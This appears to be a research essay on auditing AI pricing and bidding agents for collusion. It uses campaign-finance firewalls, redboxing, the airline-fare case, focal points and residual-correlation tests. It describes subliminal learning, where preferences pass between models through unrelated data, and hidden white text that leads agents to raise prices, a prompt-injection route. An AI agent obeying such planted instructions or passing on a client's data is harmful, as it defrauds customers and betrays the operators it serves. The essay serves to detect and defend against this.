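The strength of the effect depends on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change all of its weights. It named the cat 87 percent of the time when training was limited to a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on that is a standard way to fine-tune a model. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly under both methods. An auditor therefore can't judge a set of training data safe without knowing how the vendor will use it.

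Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6 percent accuracy answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, though still far worse than the teacher. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, about the same as the 9.3 percent for a control.

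Transfer from teacher to student does not strictly require a shared base model, although Cloud and colleagues thought it did. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports their view, since preferences for three animals failed to pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Feng and colleagues later found weak transfer between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small research models and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

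When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did. The median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different random weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19 percent of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, was also weak but detectable.

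A shared origin mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. A vendor that has access to the teacher's probabilities can't rely on a change of base model to prevent preferences from passing between two clients' agents.

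Scrambling the data may not help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. The scrambled lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

These experiments transferred preferences and a skill, not facts, so they give an auditor no reason to think that a client's maximum bid could pass from one model to another through unrelated text. A tendency to match a rival's high price is more like a preference, so it might pass this way, but none of these experiments tested pricing. Distillation is one possible explanation if two agents share an unusual habit, but if one agent seems to have the other's confidential information, the auditor should look first at memory, prompts and fine-tuning data.

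### A look-back window for models that do not forget

The FEC chose a short window because information goes stale. That reason also applies to AI agents, since last month's planned price has little value to a rival even if an agent remembers it perfectly. A short window is less suited to information that stays useful for longer, such as costs. A person who changes jobs may remember roughly what a former employer's costs were, but an agent may keep the whole spreadsheet.

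Suppose an agent stops working for seller A on March 1 and starts working for seller B on March 15. Under a 120-day rule that starts on the last day of service, the auditor would stop looking on June 29. If A's cost file is still in the agent's memory, the agent can use it for B on June 30 as easily as it could in March.

It would be better to start the clock when the agent loses access to the information. The table proposes a starting event for each way that information can carry over. None of these events has legal status.

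| Carrier | Event that starts the clock | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The supplier deletes the old client's entries, along with any summaries and backups the agent can read | The contract ends, or someone tells the agent to ignore the entries |
| Prompts and configuration files | The supplier replaces them with files written without the old client's | Someone rewords a copy |
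| Fine-tuning | The supplier switches to a model trained from a version older than the client's data | The supplier trains the same model further, which may leave the earlier learning in place |
| Distillation | The supplier switches to a model that never trained on the old client's agent | Someone removes names and prices from the training text |

A second period would then run for as long as the information is likely to stay useful. It is needed because B's agent may have used A's data to make plans before the deletion, and those plans could still be in force. If the supplier restores an old backup, the period should start again, as it does for a former employee who goes back to finish a project.

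Clearing an agent's memory also destroys evidence, so the supplier should first give a sealed copy to the platform or another third party. An auditor can then check later what the agent knew. Without that copy, a supplier that had leaked information could erase the proof with the same deletion that starts the waiting period.

### The firewall safe harbour

A vendor, former employee or political committee can protect itself in advance by setting up a firewall. Under the current regulation, the firewall must be designed and implemented to stop information from passing between people who work for the outside group and people who work, or used to work, for the campaign. It must also be described in a written policy given to all the employees, consultants and clients it affects.

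If the firewall meets both requirements, the conduct standards are not met. This protection does not apply if "specific information" indicates that, despite the firewall, someone used material information about the campaign's plans or passed it to the payer. An email containing the campaign's advertising schedule would be enough, but a general suspicion would not.

The FEC based the safe harbour on a firewall at EMILY's List, a political committee. Staff who bought its advertising were not allowed to deal with federal candidates or parties, or to discuss particular candidates with colleagues outside their team. When the agency receives a complaint, it weighs how specific and credible the allegation is against the evidence for the firewall, such as sworn statements about when staff received the policy. Teams on either side of the firewall can share managers and talk to each other, provided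 that no material information about the campaign passes between them. The agency does not treat the lack of a firewall as evidence of coordination.

Shays argued that the rule was so vague that it invited evasion. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the rule didn't clearly define an acceptable firewall and called the issue "a close question", but upheld the rule. The court accepted the FEC's view that a firewall works better if each organisation designs it around its own staff and clients, and it had to presume that the agency would enforce the rule in good faith.

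### What a firewall between agents would need

By analogy, two agents from the same vendor could share a base model without breaching a firewall, just as two teams can share a manager. But each client would need separate memory, prompts, fine-tuned weights and passwords. The agent must be unable to open another client's data, because an instruction not to use it would be only a policy.

The firewall also has to cover training. The subliminal-learning results suggest that a vendor should record which model wrote each piece of training text, in addition to checking what the text contains. Each member of the vendor's staff needs to work on only one client's agents, since an engineer who tunes both clients' agents could copy a setting from one to the other.

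The written policy should tell operators which parts of the system they share with other clients, who can see their data, and how long the vendor keeps it. A platform can be more specific than the FEC because its vendors use similar software, and it can require access logs instead of relying on sworn statements.

### Testing the firewall with marker data

An auditor can test a firewall by planting invented information on one side and checking whether it affects decisions on the other. Suppose sellers A and B also bid for stock through agents from the same vendor, and A agrees to help. The auditor creates thirty lots that exist only in a test auction. For each lot, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to write in A's confidential files that A will bid high or that A will stay out. A's agent works with those files as usual but never bids, so B's agent can't learn the planted plans from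 A's bidding.

B's agent then decides whether to enter each lot. If it knew A's plans, it would tend to enter the lots A planned to skip and avoid those where A planned to bid high. The auditor counts how often B's agent makes the choice that fits A's secret plan.

If nothing has leaked, each choice has an even chance of fitting, whatever the usual habits of B's agent. The chance of 22 or more fits out of 30 is then about 0.8 percent. A shared base model can't cause a false alarm, because the coin tosses were not in any model's training data.

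Using more lots makes the test more likely to detect a leak. If a leak leads B's agent to make the fitting choice on 80 percent of lots, a test with 30 lots and a threshold of 22 would detect it about 87 percent of the time. A test with 10 lots and a threshold of 9 has a similar false-positive rate, about 1.1 percent, but would detect the leak only 38 percent of the time.

The auditor should observe what the agent does, not just question it directly. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss most of a transferred preference. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of their student models answered "Qwen", the name of their base model, but they still brought up the teacher model's favourite animal in answers to everyday questions.

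To test for habits instead of facts, the auditor could give A's agent a harmless quirk, such as ending its bids in 7, and check whether B's agent picks it up after the vendor's next round of training. This version needs a control agent built on the same base model but never exposed to A's agent, because the base model might already favour some numbers.

The timing of the test should depend on how information could pass between clients. Shared memory could leak it within minutes, but a leak through fine-tuning can't appear until the vendor has trained a new version of the model. The markers also have to look like ordinary business records, or the vendor's software might filter them out while letting real data through.

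If the markers get through, the auditor has specific evidence that the firewall leaks. That should be enough to end the vendor's protection on the platform, but it doesn't prove that B's agent used A's real plans in any real auction. To prove that, the auditor still has to trace a real piece of A's information to one of B's decisions. If no markers get through, the result covers only the routes and period the auditor tested. The vendor should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes how it stores memory or trains its models.

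## Separating coordination from common reaction to public information

An agent may seem to know a rival's plans because a supplier leaked them or because the rival posted them on its website. Campaign-finance law accounts for the second possibility with an exception for information from public sources, but campaigns have found ways to send instructions to outside groups in public.

### The public-source exception

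Under the public-source exception in the eCFR text, information that mattered to an advertisement doesn't count toward meeting a conduct standard if it came from a publicly available source. The exception covers every conduct standard except request or suggestion. The Federal Election Commission added the exception in 2006 and had first proposed that it cover requests too. It left them out because some commenters objected that a campaign could privately ask for an advertisement, and the group could then escape the rule by basing part of the advertisement on public material. The agency also reasoned that a request counts because the campaign asked, whatever information came with it, while the other four standards depend on information reaching whoever makes the advertisement.

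The group that pays for an ad has to show that its information was public. It might show that it used a television station's public file to plan its purchases, or took its themes from a candidate's speeches or press releases. If it can't, the agency still doesn't presume coordination, and an investigator has to prove the other elements of the test.

The exception depends on where the information came from, so it isn't enough that the same facts were public somewhere. Suppose a campaign privately tells a super PAC on Monday that it will stop advertising in Ohio, and announces this on Wednesday. If the super PAC bought Ohio slots on Tuesday, it can't have relied on the announcement. To check whether an AI agent got its information from a public page, the auditor needs the log entry showing when the agent read the page and a copy of the page as it was then, since the page's owner may have edited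 it later.

### Redboxing

"Redboxing" is when a campaign posts instructions for outside groups on a public web page, sometimes inside a red box. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, explains the usual code in *The Illusion of Independence*. A campaign writes "voters need to read" to request direct mail, "voters need to see" to request television, and "voters need to see on the go" to request digital advertising.

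NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* describes a case in the 2026 Senate race in Texas. James Talarico's campaign website listed messages for voters, including his support for capping insulin costs and for "affordable prescription drugs from Canada", and his opposition to "puppet politicians". The page said it was most important to reach voters around San Antonio, Austin and Harlingen-McAllen. A super PAC called Lone Star Rising spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement that made the same points and used both phrases. It ran in all three areas, but also in Dallas, Houston and elsewhere. The shared wording suggests that someone at the super PAC had read the page, although a group can also pick up a candidate's slogans from speeches. The choice of areas is weaker evidence because the super PAC advertised well beyond them.

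The FEC does not treat such pages as coordination, and it explained its reasoning in a case about a tweet from February 2020. Michael Halle, a senior official in Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign, wrote that Buttigieg's military experience and closing message worked everywhere, "especially in Nevada where it's critical they see this on the air". VoteVets, a political committee that supported Buttigieg, then spent about $639,000 on television advertisements in Nevada. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint, but the commissioners voted 4–2 that there was no reason to believe anyone had broken the law, according to the official case file, *MUR #7700*.

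In *Statement of Reasons*, the four commissioners in the majority (Dickerson, Cooksey and colleagues) relied mainly on an explanation the agency published in 2003. Under it, a request counts if a campaign emails it to a particular group of people, but not if the campaign posts it publicly. The commissioners also thought the facts fitted independent action. VoteVets had already reported about $610,000 in spending to support Buttigieg, its earlier advertisements had similar themes, and it said it did not need a tweet to know that Nevada would vote soon after New Hampshire.

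*CLC Files Complaint Alleging Illegal Coordination Between Buttigieg Campaign and Super PAC* correctly points out that the FEC expressly declined to extend the public-source exception to requests, but the agency's stated concern in 2006 was with requests that campaigns make privately. A public request falls outside the rule on requests because the FEC doesn't regard it as a request at all, not because the exception covers it.

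The commissioners' argument about VoteVets' earlier spending is more convincing than their rule about audiences, which assumes that a message is for the public if the public can open it. In 2022, Julia Brownley's congressional campaign posted that several groups of women "need to see on OTT and digital" (OTT is an industry term for streaming television) a message about abortion. Three days later, a super PAC paid for advertisements that closely followed the message. In 2026, according to NOTUS, a Florida candidate linked to a similar memo only through a thin line at the bottom of the campaign's website. Few ordinary voters would find that link or know what OTT meant. The Democratic Party's committee for House races maintains that its own pages are for the general public.

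Maine has taken a stricter position. McCauley (2026), in *Maine Ethics suggests going further than federal rules in policing candidate communications*, reports that the state's ethics commission unanimously agreed in May to warn candidates about redboxing. If a political committee runs an advertisement in response to the instructions, the candidate has probably received a contribution, even without any private contact. The state lawyer who drafted the warning acknowledged that it could prompt a free-speech lawsuit, and a campaign's lawyer called the warning "a de facto ban". The FEC could not have done the same this year because it had too few commissioners to make new rulings.

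### Airline fares as messages to rivals

A seller that publishes its prices informs customers and rivals at the same time. Antitrust enforcers had to separate these two uses of published prices in a case against eight US airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned. The company collected fare changes from almost every domestic airline at least once each working day and sent them to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used.

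The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how the airlines allegedly negotiated through this system. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a "first ticket date", a future date on which they would supposedly go on sale. Since nobody could buy the fares yet, the airline lost no customers while it waited. Rivals that agreed filed the same fares with the same date, and those that disagreed filed counterproposals. The airlines kept postponing the date until they all had the same increase in place.

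Airlines could also bargain across routes. In April 1989, Delta offered discounts on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, two of American's hubs. American wanted the discounts limited to a few flights, so it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. It marked the fares on both routes with the same footnote code and the same "last ticket date", the date they were due to end. A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta then restricted its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew its Atlanta fares before their stated end date. Some travellers between Dallas and Chicago paid up to $138 more for a return ticket.

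The department alleged more than fifty such agreements. An economist estimated that one of them cost consumers at least $11 million in 29 of the roughly 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without a trial or any admission, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Much of this information was available to travel agents, but they couldn't use it as the airlines did because their systems displayed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes. The airlines had programs that sorted every fare change to find links between routes. The dates also turned out to be wrong 54 percent of the time.

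One traveller, Michael London, objected that advance notice of lower fares had helped him save money. The Department of Justice replied that fares with future sale dates were not useful for planning because they often never went on sale. That goes slightly too far, since a date that is right almost half the time can still help someone with flexible plans, though probably not enough to make up for the higher fares.

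The settlement restricted what airlines could publish, but each airline could still consider all public information about its rivals' fares when it set its own. It banned first ticket dates completely. An airline could announce when a sale would end if it also advertised the date in a way that reached likely customers. It could not publish fares "intended solely to communicate" its plans to rivals. An example is a fare listed beside a cheaper but otherwise identical one, because no sensible traveller would buy the more expensive ticket.

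### Agents that read the same pages

No regulator or court has applied the public-source exception or the airline settlement to AI agents. By analogy, two agents that react to the same weather report or news feed are using public information, as VoteVets said it did when it looked at the election calendar. If the feed contains rivals' pooled private data, the auditor should treat the feed as a shared supplier.

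The format of a notice is weaker evidence of its audience than it was in the airline case, because customers' shopping agents can sort thousands of prices just as sellers' agents can. A price file that no person would want to read may therefore have a legitimate use.

Hidden text is more suspicious than visible text. *Agentic AI*, by the antitrust lawyers Prompers, Ford and colleagues, describes instructions in tiny white letters on a white background, which a person would miss but an agent would read. Competitors could use such text in their regular publications to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. The paper treats this as a form of collusion. But a rule like the FEC's, which depends only on public access, could count the instruction as a public statement because anyone can open the page.

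An agent may obey hidden text because a security weakness leads it to follow instructions from any page it reads, rather than because it has accepted an offer on its operator's behalf. The auditor should check whether the operator knew about the text and whether the operator had published similar instructions for its rivals.

### Focal points

Agents can also settle on the same choice without any message, public or private. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to match one another but can't communicate often pick the option that stands out, called a focal point. If two people each have to name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, random choices would match 1 percent of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

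Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than twenty language models on questions that researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer:

agreement = sum of m(m − 1) over all the options ÷ n(n − 1)

Agreement is the sum of m(m − 1) across all options, divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of participants and m is the number who chose a particular option. Suppose ten agents choose among five prices, and seven pick one price, two pick another and one picks a third. Agreement is (42 + 2 + 0) / 90, or about 0.49, compared with an expected 0.2 if the agents chose at random.

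In the main comparison, seven models agreed with each other more than people did when asked just to pick an answer. Their advantage shrank when they were asked to guess or match another participant's choice, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed substantially more because their answers varied less. Agents on related models may therefore match even when they aren't instructed to.

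Agents can make the same choice for a trivial reason. When the researchers had one OpenAI model reason for longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two purchasing agents that read the same public list of suppliers might both choose the top one simply because it is listed first.

Another experiment resembles rivals dividing up a market. Two players each decide, without communicating, which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues set the same OpenAI model against recorded human choices. The model performed about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player.

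Two sellers' agents could divide customers by distance without communicating. If they split a city along its river, that is weak evidence of contact, because the river is a focal point, an obvious boundary that each agent could choose independently. If one takes the postcodes ending in 3, 4 and 8 and the other takes the rest, a focal point is a much less likely explanation.

### Four questions about public information

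An auditor could combine the lessons of redboxing and the airline case by asking four questions in order. No regulator or court has adopted this test.

1. **Was the information public?** The agent must have got it from a source open to people outside the group of suspected coordinators, and before it made the decision. If it didn't, the auditor should trace how the information reached the agent.
2. **Would an independent agent have used it in this way?** The auditor can look at what the agent did in similar situations before, and at what agents with no link to the publisher did with the same information. With enough decisions, statistical methods can remove the effect of public facts. If an independent agent would have acted the same way, the reaction is not evidence of coordination and the auditor can stop.
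3. **Was it addressed to other agents?** Signs include hidden text, a rival's name or product code, and wording that customers would not understand. Being addressed to agents is not enough, since a shop might reasonably post its returns policy for shopping agents.
4. **Did it have any use apart from coordinating them?** The auditor should look for customers, investors or others who could have acted on the information, and check whether the publisher kept to what it announced.

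Asking early whether each agent used public information independently protects agents that only read the same news from being wrongly found to coordinate. That question should settle most cases of shared reaction to public facts before the auditor has to judge anyone's reasons for publishing.

### An example with one notice

Sellers A and B each charge $100 for a pallet of cardboard. On Monday, A's agent adds a line to a price file on A's public website, listing a price of $108 from Friday. On Tuesday, B's agent reads the file and posts the same price with the same starting date. On Friday, both prices go up.

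The information was public, and B's logs show that its agent opened the file before acting and received nothing else from A.

It is less clear whether an independent agent would have matched the price. Each pallet still costs B $80. If only A raises its price, B can expect to sell 150 pallets a week at $100 and earn $3,000. If B matches, it will sell 95 pallets at $108 and earn $2,660. An agent that cared only about the coming week would stay at $100. But if A will go back to $100 when B doesn't follow, B's profit will soon fall to its usual $2,000, so a patient agent might match without any agreement. The $108 price is weak evidence of coordination, because A's notice made it the obvious choice. B's early reply is stronger evidence, since B could have waited to see whether A really raised its price.

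The auditor then finds that A's agent put the notice in a field that the shop's pages don't display and attached B's product code to it. Customers could not see the notice, so they could not use it to buy early, and nobody else except B had a use for it. The notice was addressed to B. As in the airline case, the natural reading is that A proposed an increase and B accepted. The auditor would still need to find out whether either operator knew.

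The result would change if the mill that supplies both sellers had publicly raised its price by $8 a pallet and A had emailed its customers about the increase. B would then have had its own reason to charge $108, and the auditor could stop after asking what an independent agent would have done.

### Open coordination or reading the news

Any exception for public information can be criticized as too broad or too narrow. A broad exception lets rivals coordinate as long as they do it in the open, as campaigns and super PACs now do through redboxing. Under a narrow one, an operator can get into trouble because its agent read a newspaper or a competitor's price list. Cautious operators would stop their agents from looking at rivals' prices, and customers would lose the benefit of sellers undercutting each other.

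The airline settlement offers a way to separate coordination from common reaction to public information, because it restricted what airlines could publish. A similar rule would let a seller's agent read a rival's price and undercut it, but would prohibit the seller from posting a coded proposal, even on a public page.

This reply doesn't cover a notice that serves both customers and rivals. If A had posted its coming $108 price on the product page with no change in costs, customers could have used the warning to buy early and B to plan its own increase. A ban on notices meant "solely" for rivals would not apply. The Department of Justice banned first ticket dates altogether, accepting that travellers like London would lose some information. A platform could accept a similar loss and require every posted price to be available to buy immediately.

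Regulators have less room to do this in politics, where the notice is speech about an election. Cooksey, one of the commissioners in the VoteVets case, has since defended redboxing on free-speech grounds. A campaign can also turn most instructions into an ordinary message to voters by removing the code words, and a super PAC would still know how to act on it.

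## Measuring whether agents' decisions depend on each other

A single price notice gives an auditor little basis for judging whether an independent agent would have done the same thing. With hundreds of decisions, the auditor can estimate how each agent responds to public facts, remove that response, and measure how strongly the remaining variation is correlated across agents. Xu and colleagues note that investigators already use this residual correlation as a standard screen for cartels.

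### The procedure

For bidding agents, the auditor would work through five steps:

1. Collect every bid, along with the public facts that were available before it, such as the size of the order and the number of bidders.
2. For each agent, fit a formula that predicts its bids from those facts. Each agent needs its own formula because one may care more about size and another about urgency.
3. Subtract the predicted bid from the actual bid. The difference is the residual.
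4. For each pair of agents, correlate the residuals over the rounds in which both took part.
5. Compare the result with the correlations of pairs known to be independent.

The table shows a made-up example with two agents and four rounds.

| Round | A: predicted | A: actual | A: residual | B: predicted | B: actual | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | +3 | 48 | 50 | +2 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 61 | 60 | −1 |
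| 3 | 55 | 57 | +2 | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | −3 | 69 | 65 | −4 |

The public facts predicted that both agents would bid most in round 4, so the fact that they did is not evidence of a link. The residuals are more informative, because both agents bid above their predictions in the same rounds. Multiplying the two residuals in each round and adding the products gives 26. The squared residuals add up to 26 for A and 30 for B, so the correlation is 26 / √(26 × 30), or about 0.93.

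Four rounds are far too few to rely on, since two unrelated bidders would show a correlation of 0.93 or more about 3 percent of the time. Over 200 rounds, their correlation would rarely exceed 0.14.

The result can change depending on which public facts the auditor includes in the formula. If the auditor leaves out a fact that both agents respond to, such as a fuel price, their common reaction stays in the residuals and looks like a link between them. But if the formula includes a rival's last price, which is also public, the residuals will no longer show the reactions that sustain tacit collusion. It is safer to run the calculation both with and without rivals' past prices and report both results.

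### Why one agent's record is not enough

In the auction case, two firms' agents share a base model and each firm's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent and 1/2 if they are identical, because identical bids are both low more often. They both fall below 0.5 half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for independent bids. (The chance that two independent bids both fall below some level x is x × x, and adding up x × 2x over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives the average of 2/3.)

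Each firm's own record looks the same whether its agent bids independently or in lockstep with another, so a test that uses only one record can't distinguish the two cases. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of independent agents, it will also flag only 5 percent of agents that bid in lockstep. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, single-agent tests did no better than this even with 20,000 rounds, while tests that compared pairs of agents in the same data could detect the link every time.

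However, if the shared influence carries over from one round to the next, each agent's residuals will resemble its own residuals from the round before. An auditor can see this resemblance in a single agent's record, but it doesn't show that any other agent is under the same influence.

Linked bidders do not always gain what the seller loses. Suppose two agents bid for an item worth 1 to each, and a third bidder always offers 0.9. When the two agents move from independent to identical bids, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.910 to 0.905. The agents' combined profit also falls, from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they outbid the third bidder less often. But when the outside bidders' offers also varied unpredictably, linked bidding raised the linked agents' profit in every configuration Xu and colleagues tried. An auditor who looks only for bidders whose profit rose could still miss a real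 link.

### An experiment with twenty models

To test whether real language models bid alike, Xu and colleagues gave three prompts to each of twenty models from nineteen developers, creating sixty agents. The agents all bid on the same invented orders, which had six features, including size, urgency and the number of competing bidders. They bid for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The agents formed 60 pairs with the same model and 1,710 with different models.

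The researchers calculated the residuals for three hypothetical auditors. The first saw only two features of each order, and the second saw all six. Both assumed that bids rise or fall in a straight line with each feature. The third and strictest auditor also allowed for curved relationships and for features that affect bids in combination. This auditor predicted each bid with a formula fitted to other rounds, so that a flexible formula could not match a bid merely because it had been fitted to it.

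At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation between agents on the same model was +0.110 for the auditor who saw two features, +0.059 for the auditor who saw six, and +0.053 (95 percent interval 0.030 to 0.078) for the strictest auditor. For agents on different models, the figures were +0.023, zero and +0.0001. So about half of the apparent correlation between same-model agents was a shared reaction to features that the weakest auditor hadn't seen. The rest remained even for the strictest auditor, and only between agents on the same model.

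The link weakened at higher temperatures, as the table of same-model correlations shows.

| Temperature | Auditor who sees two features | Strictest auditor | 95% interval for the strictest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.147 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.110 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 |
| 1.0 | +0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 |
| 1.4 | +0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 |

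For the strictest auditor, the interval excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3. The downward trend as temperature rises is better supported. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's results, a trend this strong appeared only about 0.2 percent of the time. Higher temperatures add each agent's own randomness to its bids, which hides whatever the agents share. They also make the bids more erratic, with the typical spread rising from 10.1 to 18.1 across the temperature range, an increase many operators would not accept.

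A correlation of 0.053 between two agents' bids has little effect on the seller. Suppose each agent's bids average $100, and their unexplained variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10. The higher of the two bids averages $105.64 if they are independent and $105.49 if their correlation is 0.053, so the seller loses an average of 15 cents. With a correlation of 0.5, the seller would lose $1.65.

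A correlation this weak is also hard to detect in any one pair. With 200 rounds, an ordinary test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would detect a true correlation of 0.053 only about 12 percent of the time. The auditor would need about 2,800 rounds for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Xu and colleagues could measure it because they averaged over sixty pairs.

Results also varied widely between developers, from about +0.17 to −0.05, so sharing a model does not always link two agents' bids. Many of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models now available to operators.

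### When unlinked bidders already move together

An auditor can check whether a correlation is more than chance by shuffling the order of one agent's residuals, which breaks any real link, and measuring the correlation again. But this doesn't show whether the correlation is higher than honest bidders produce in that market, so the auditor also needs a reference group of pairs of honest bidders. For a 5 percent false-positive rate, the threshold has to be above the correlations of 95 percent of those pairs.

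Xu and colleagues measured such a threshold in a real market within Ethereum, a blockchain. Companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain, and the money goes to whoever has the right to add the next one. The data covered 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. After the researchers removed the effect of public information, 44.5 percent of the variation between bidders remained unexplained.

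Before any cleaning, the threshold was about +0.91. Some builders lawfully run several bidding identities, so the researchers removed pairs that outside records traced to the same operator, which lowered the threshold to +0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which might indicate shared equipment, lowered it to +0.50. If chance were the only source of correlation, a threshold of about 0.03 would have been enough with 20,000 shared rounds, even allowing for the number of pairs tested.

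Collecting more data barely lowered the threshold. For 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, it fell only from 0.910 to 0.893 when the number of rounds analyzed rose from 100 to 3,000, while the correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028. More rounds make each pair's measured correlation more precise without making the bidders less alike.

A better formula might lower the threshold, but one obvious attempt, removing the five strongest patterns common to all the builders' bids, lowered it only to 0.825. The adjustment also added noise, which doubled the level that chance could produce.

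A good deal of harm could go unnoticed below such a threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders whose bids were correlated at about +0.50 could take 4.6 percent of the sellers' revenue, or 10.6 percent at the uncleaned threshold. Two builders acting together could take less than 1 percent in either case.

A weakness of the reference group is that its pairs were not known to be independent. Nobody had shown them to be linked, but ownership records covered only half the builders on the day the researchers could check, and could not include any builder that had never won an auction. If some of these pairs had a hidden common owner or a secret agreement, they would have raised the threshold. But some of the pairs removed for their timing may have been real competitors, in which case the threshold of +0.50 is too low.

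A high correlation doesn't show what kind of link two bidders have. Five pairs in the data, each belonging to a single operator, had correlations of up to +0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but a conspiracy might look the same. Because lawful and unlawful links can look identical in bidding data, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent bidders in a market instead of trying to detect conspiracies.

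An auditor can narrow down the explanations for a correlation by choosing the right reference group. If two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.40, the auditor should compare them with other pairs on that model whose operators have no known connection. If those pairs average 0.05 and rarely exceed 0.15, the shared model is a poor explanation for 0.40. Comparing the two agents with unconnected pairs that use the same data provider would test whether the provider is responsible. Any correlation that neither explains could still come from a leak, an agreement or a public fact the auditor missed, and the auditor can't tell which from the bids alone.

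The two halves of the Xu study also concern different kinds of bidder. The experiment used language models and invented orders, while the block builders are real companies that do not bid with language models. The threshold of 0.50 needed for block builders therefore does not show that a correlation of 0.053 is undetectable among AI agents. In the experiment, agents on different models had almost no residual correlation, so a market of such agents might allow a far lower threshold. An auditor has to measure the threshold in the market under investigation.

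### Why forecasting errors look so different

In forecasting, models from different developers seem much more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a temperature of 0.1. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave the event minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

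The models might have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions had closed between 2019 and 2025. The study therefore flagged the 27 percent of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Leaving those out raised the average correlation only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with bidding by noting that a forecast has a true answer, which all competent models approach, while a bid has none. This explanation is incomplete, because getting closer to the truth makes errors smaller, not more alike. The errors also correlate because the study calculated them by subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast. Suppose half of all events happen and two forecasters guess independently and at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of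 about 0.86, because both guesses are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the shared outcomes, not from shared habits of thought. The 0.1 to 0.3 range for people comes from earlier research, not from human forecasts on the same 568 questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

The correlation also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across all questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. They then subtracted from each error the model's average error on that question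 in the same run. The remaining errors of agents on the same model were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and +0.03.

A model tends to make the same mistake each time it answers a given question, and its individual answers vary independently around that mistake. This helps explain why the forecasting and bidding results differ. The forecasting study did not adjust for the questions, so every shared mistake counted towards the correlation. Xu and colleagues' strictest auditor removed most of what the orders had in common. The remaining +0.053 may reflect bidding habits of each model that the auditor's formula could not capture, so it is not evidence that anything passed between the agents.

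### Regret audits

Residual correlation does not show whether prices are too high. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that looks at one seller at a time and checks whether it is competing. The auditor calculates how much more the seller could have earned by replacing some of its prices, assuming that its rivals' prices had stayed the same:

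regret = the largest possible average of (profit with replacement prices − actual profit)

The replacements must follow a fixed rule, such as "charge $95 whenever you charged $100". If no such rule would have earned the seller noticeably more, the seller was already responding to its rivals about as well as it could. Hartline and colleagues count that as non-collusive.

In the simulated market from Lee's pricing experiments, a seller earns 0.20 per round when everyone charges the monopoly price and would earn 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, so its regret is at least 0.14 per round. The seller may have kept its price high to avoid a price war, but the calculation leaves out retaliation. A regret audit can therefore detect tacit collusion without any messages or proof of an agreement.

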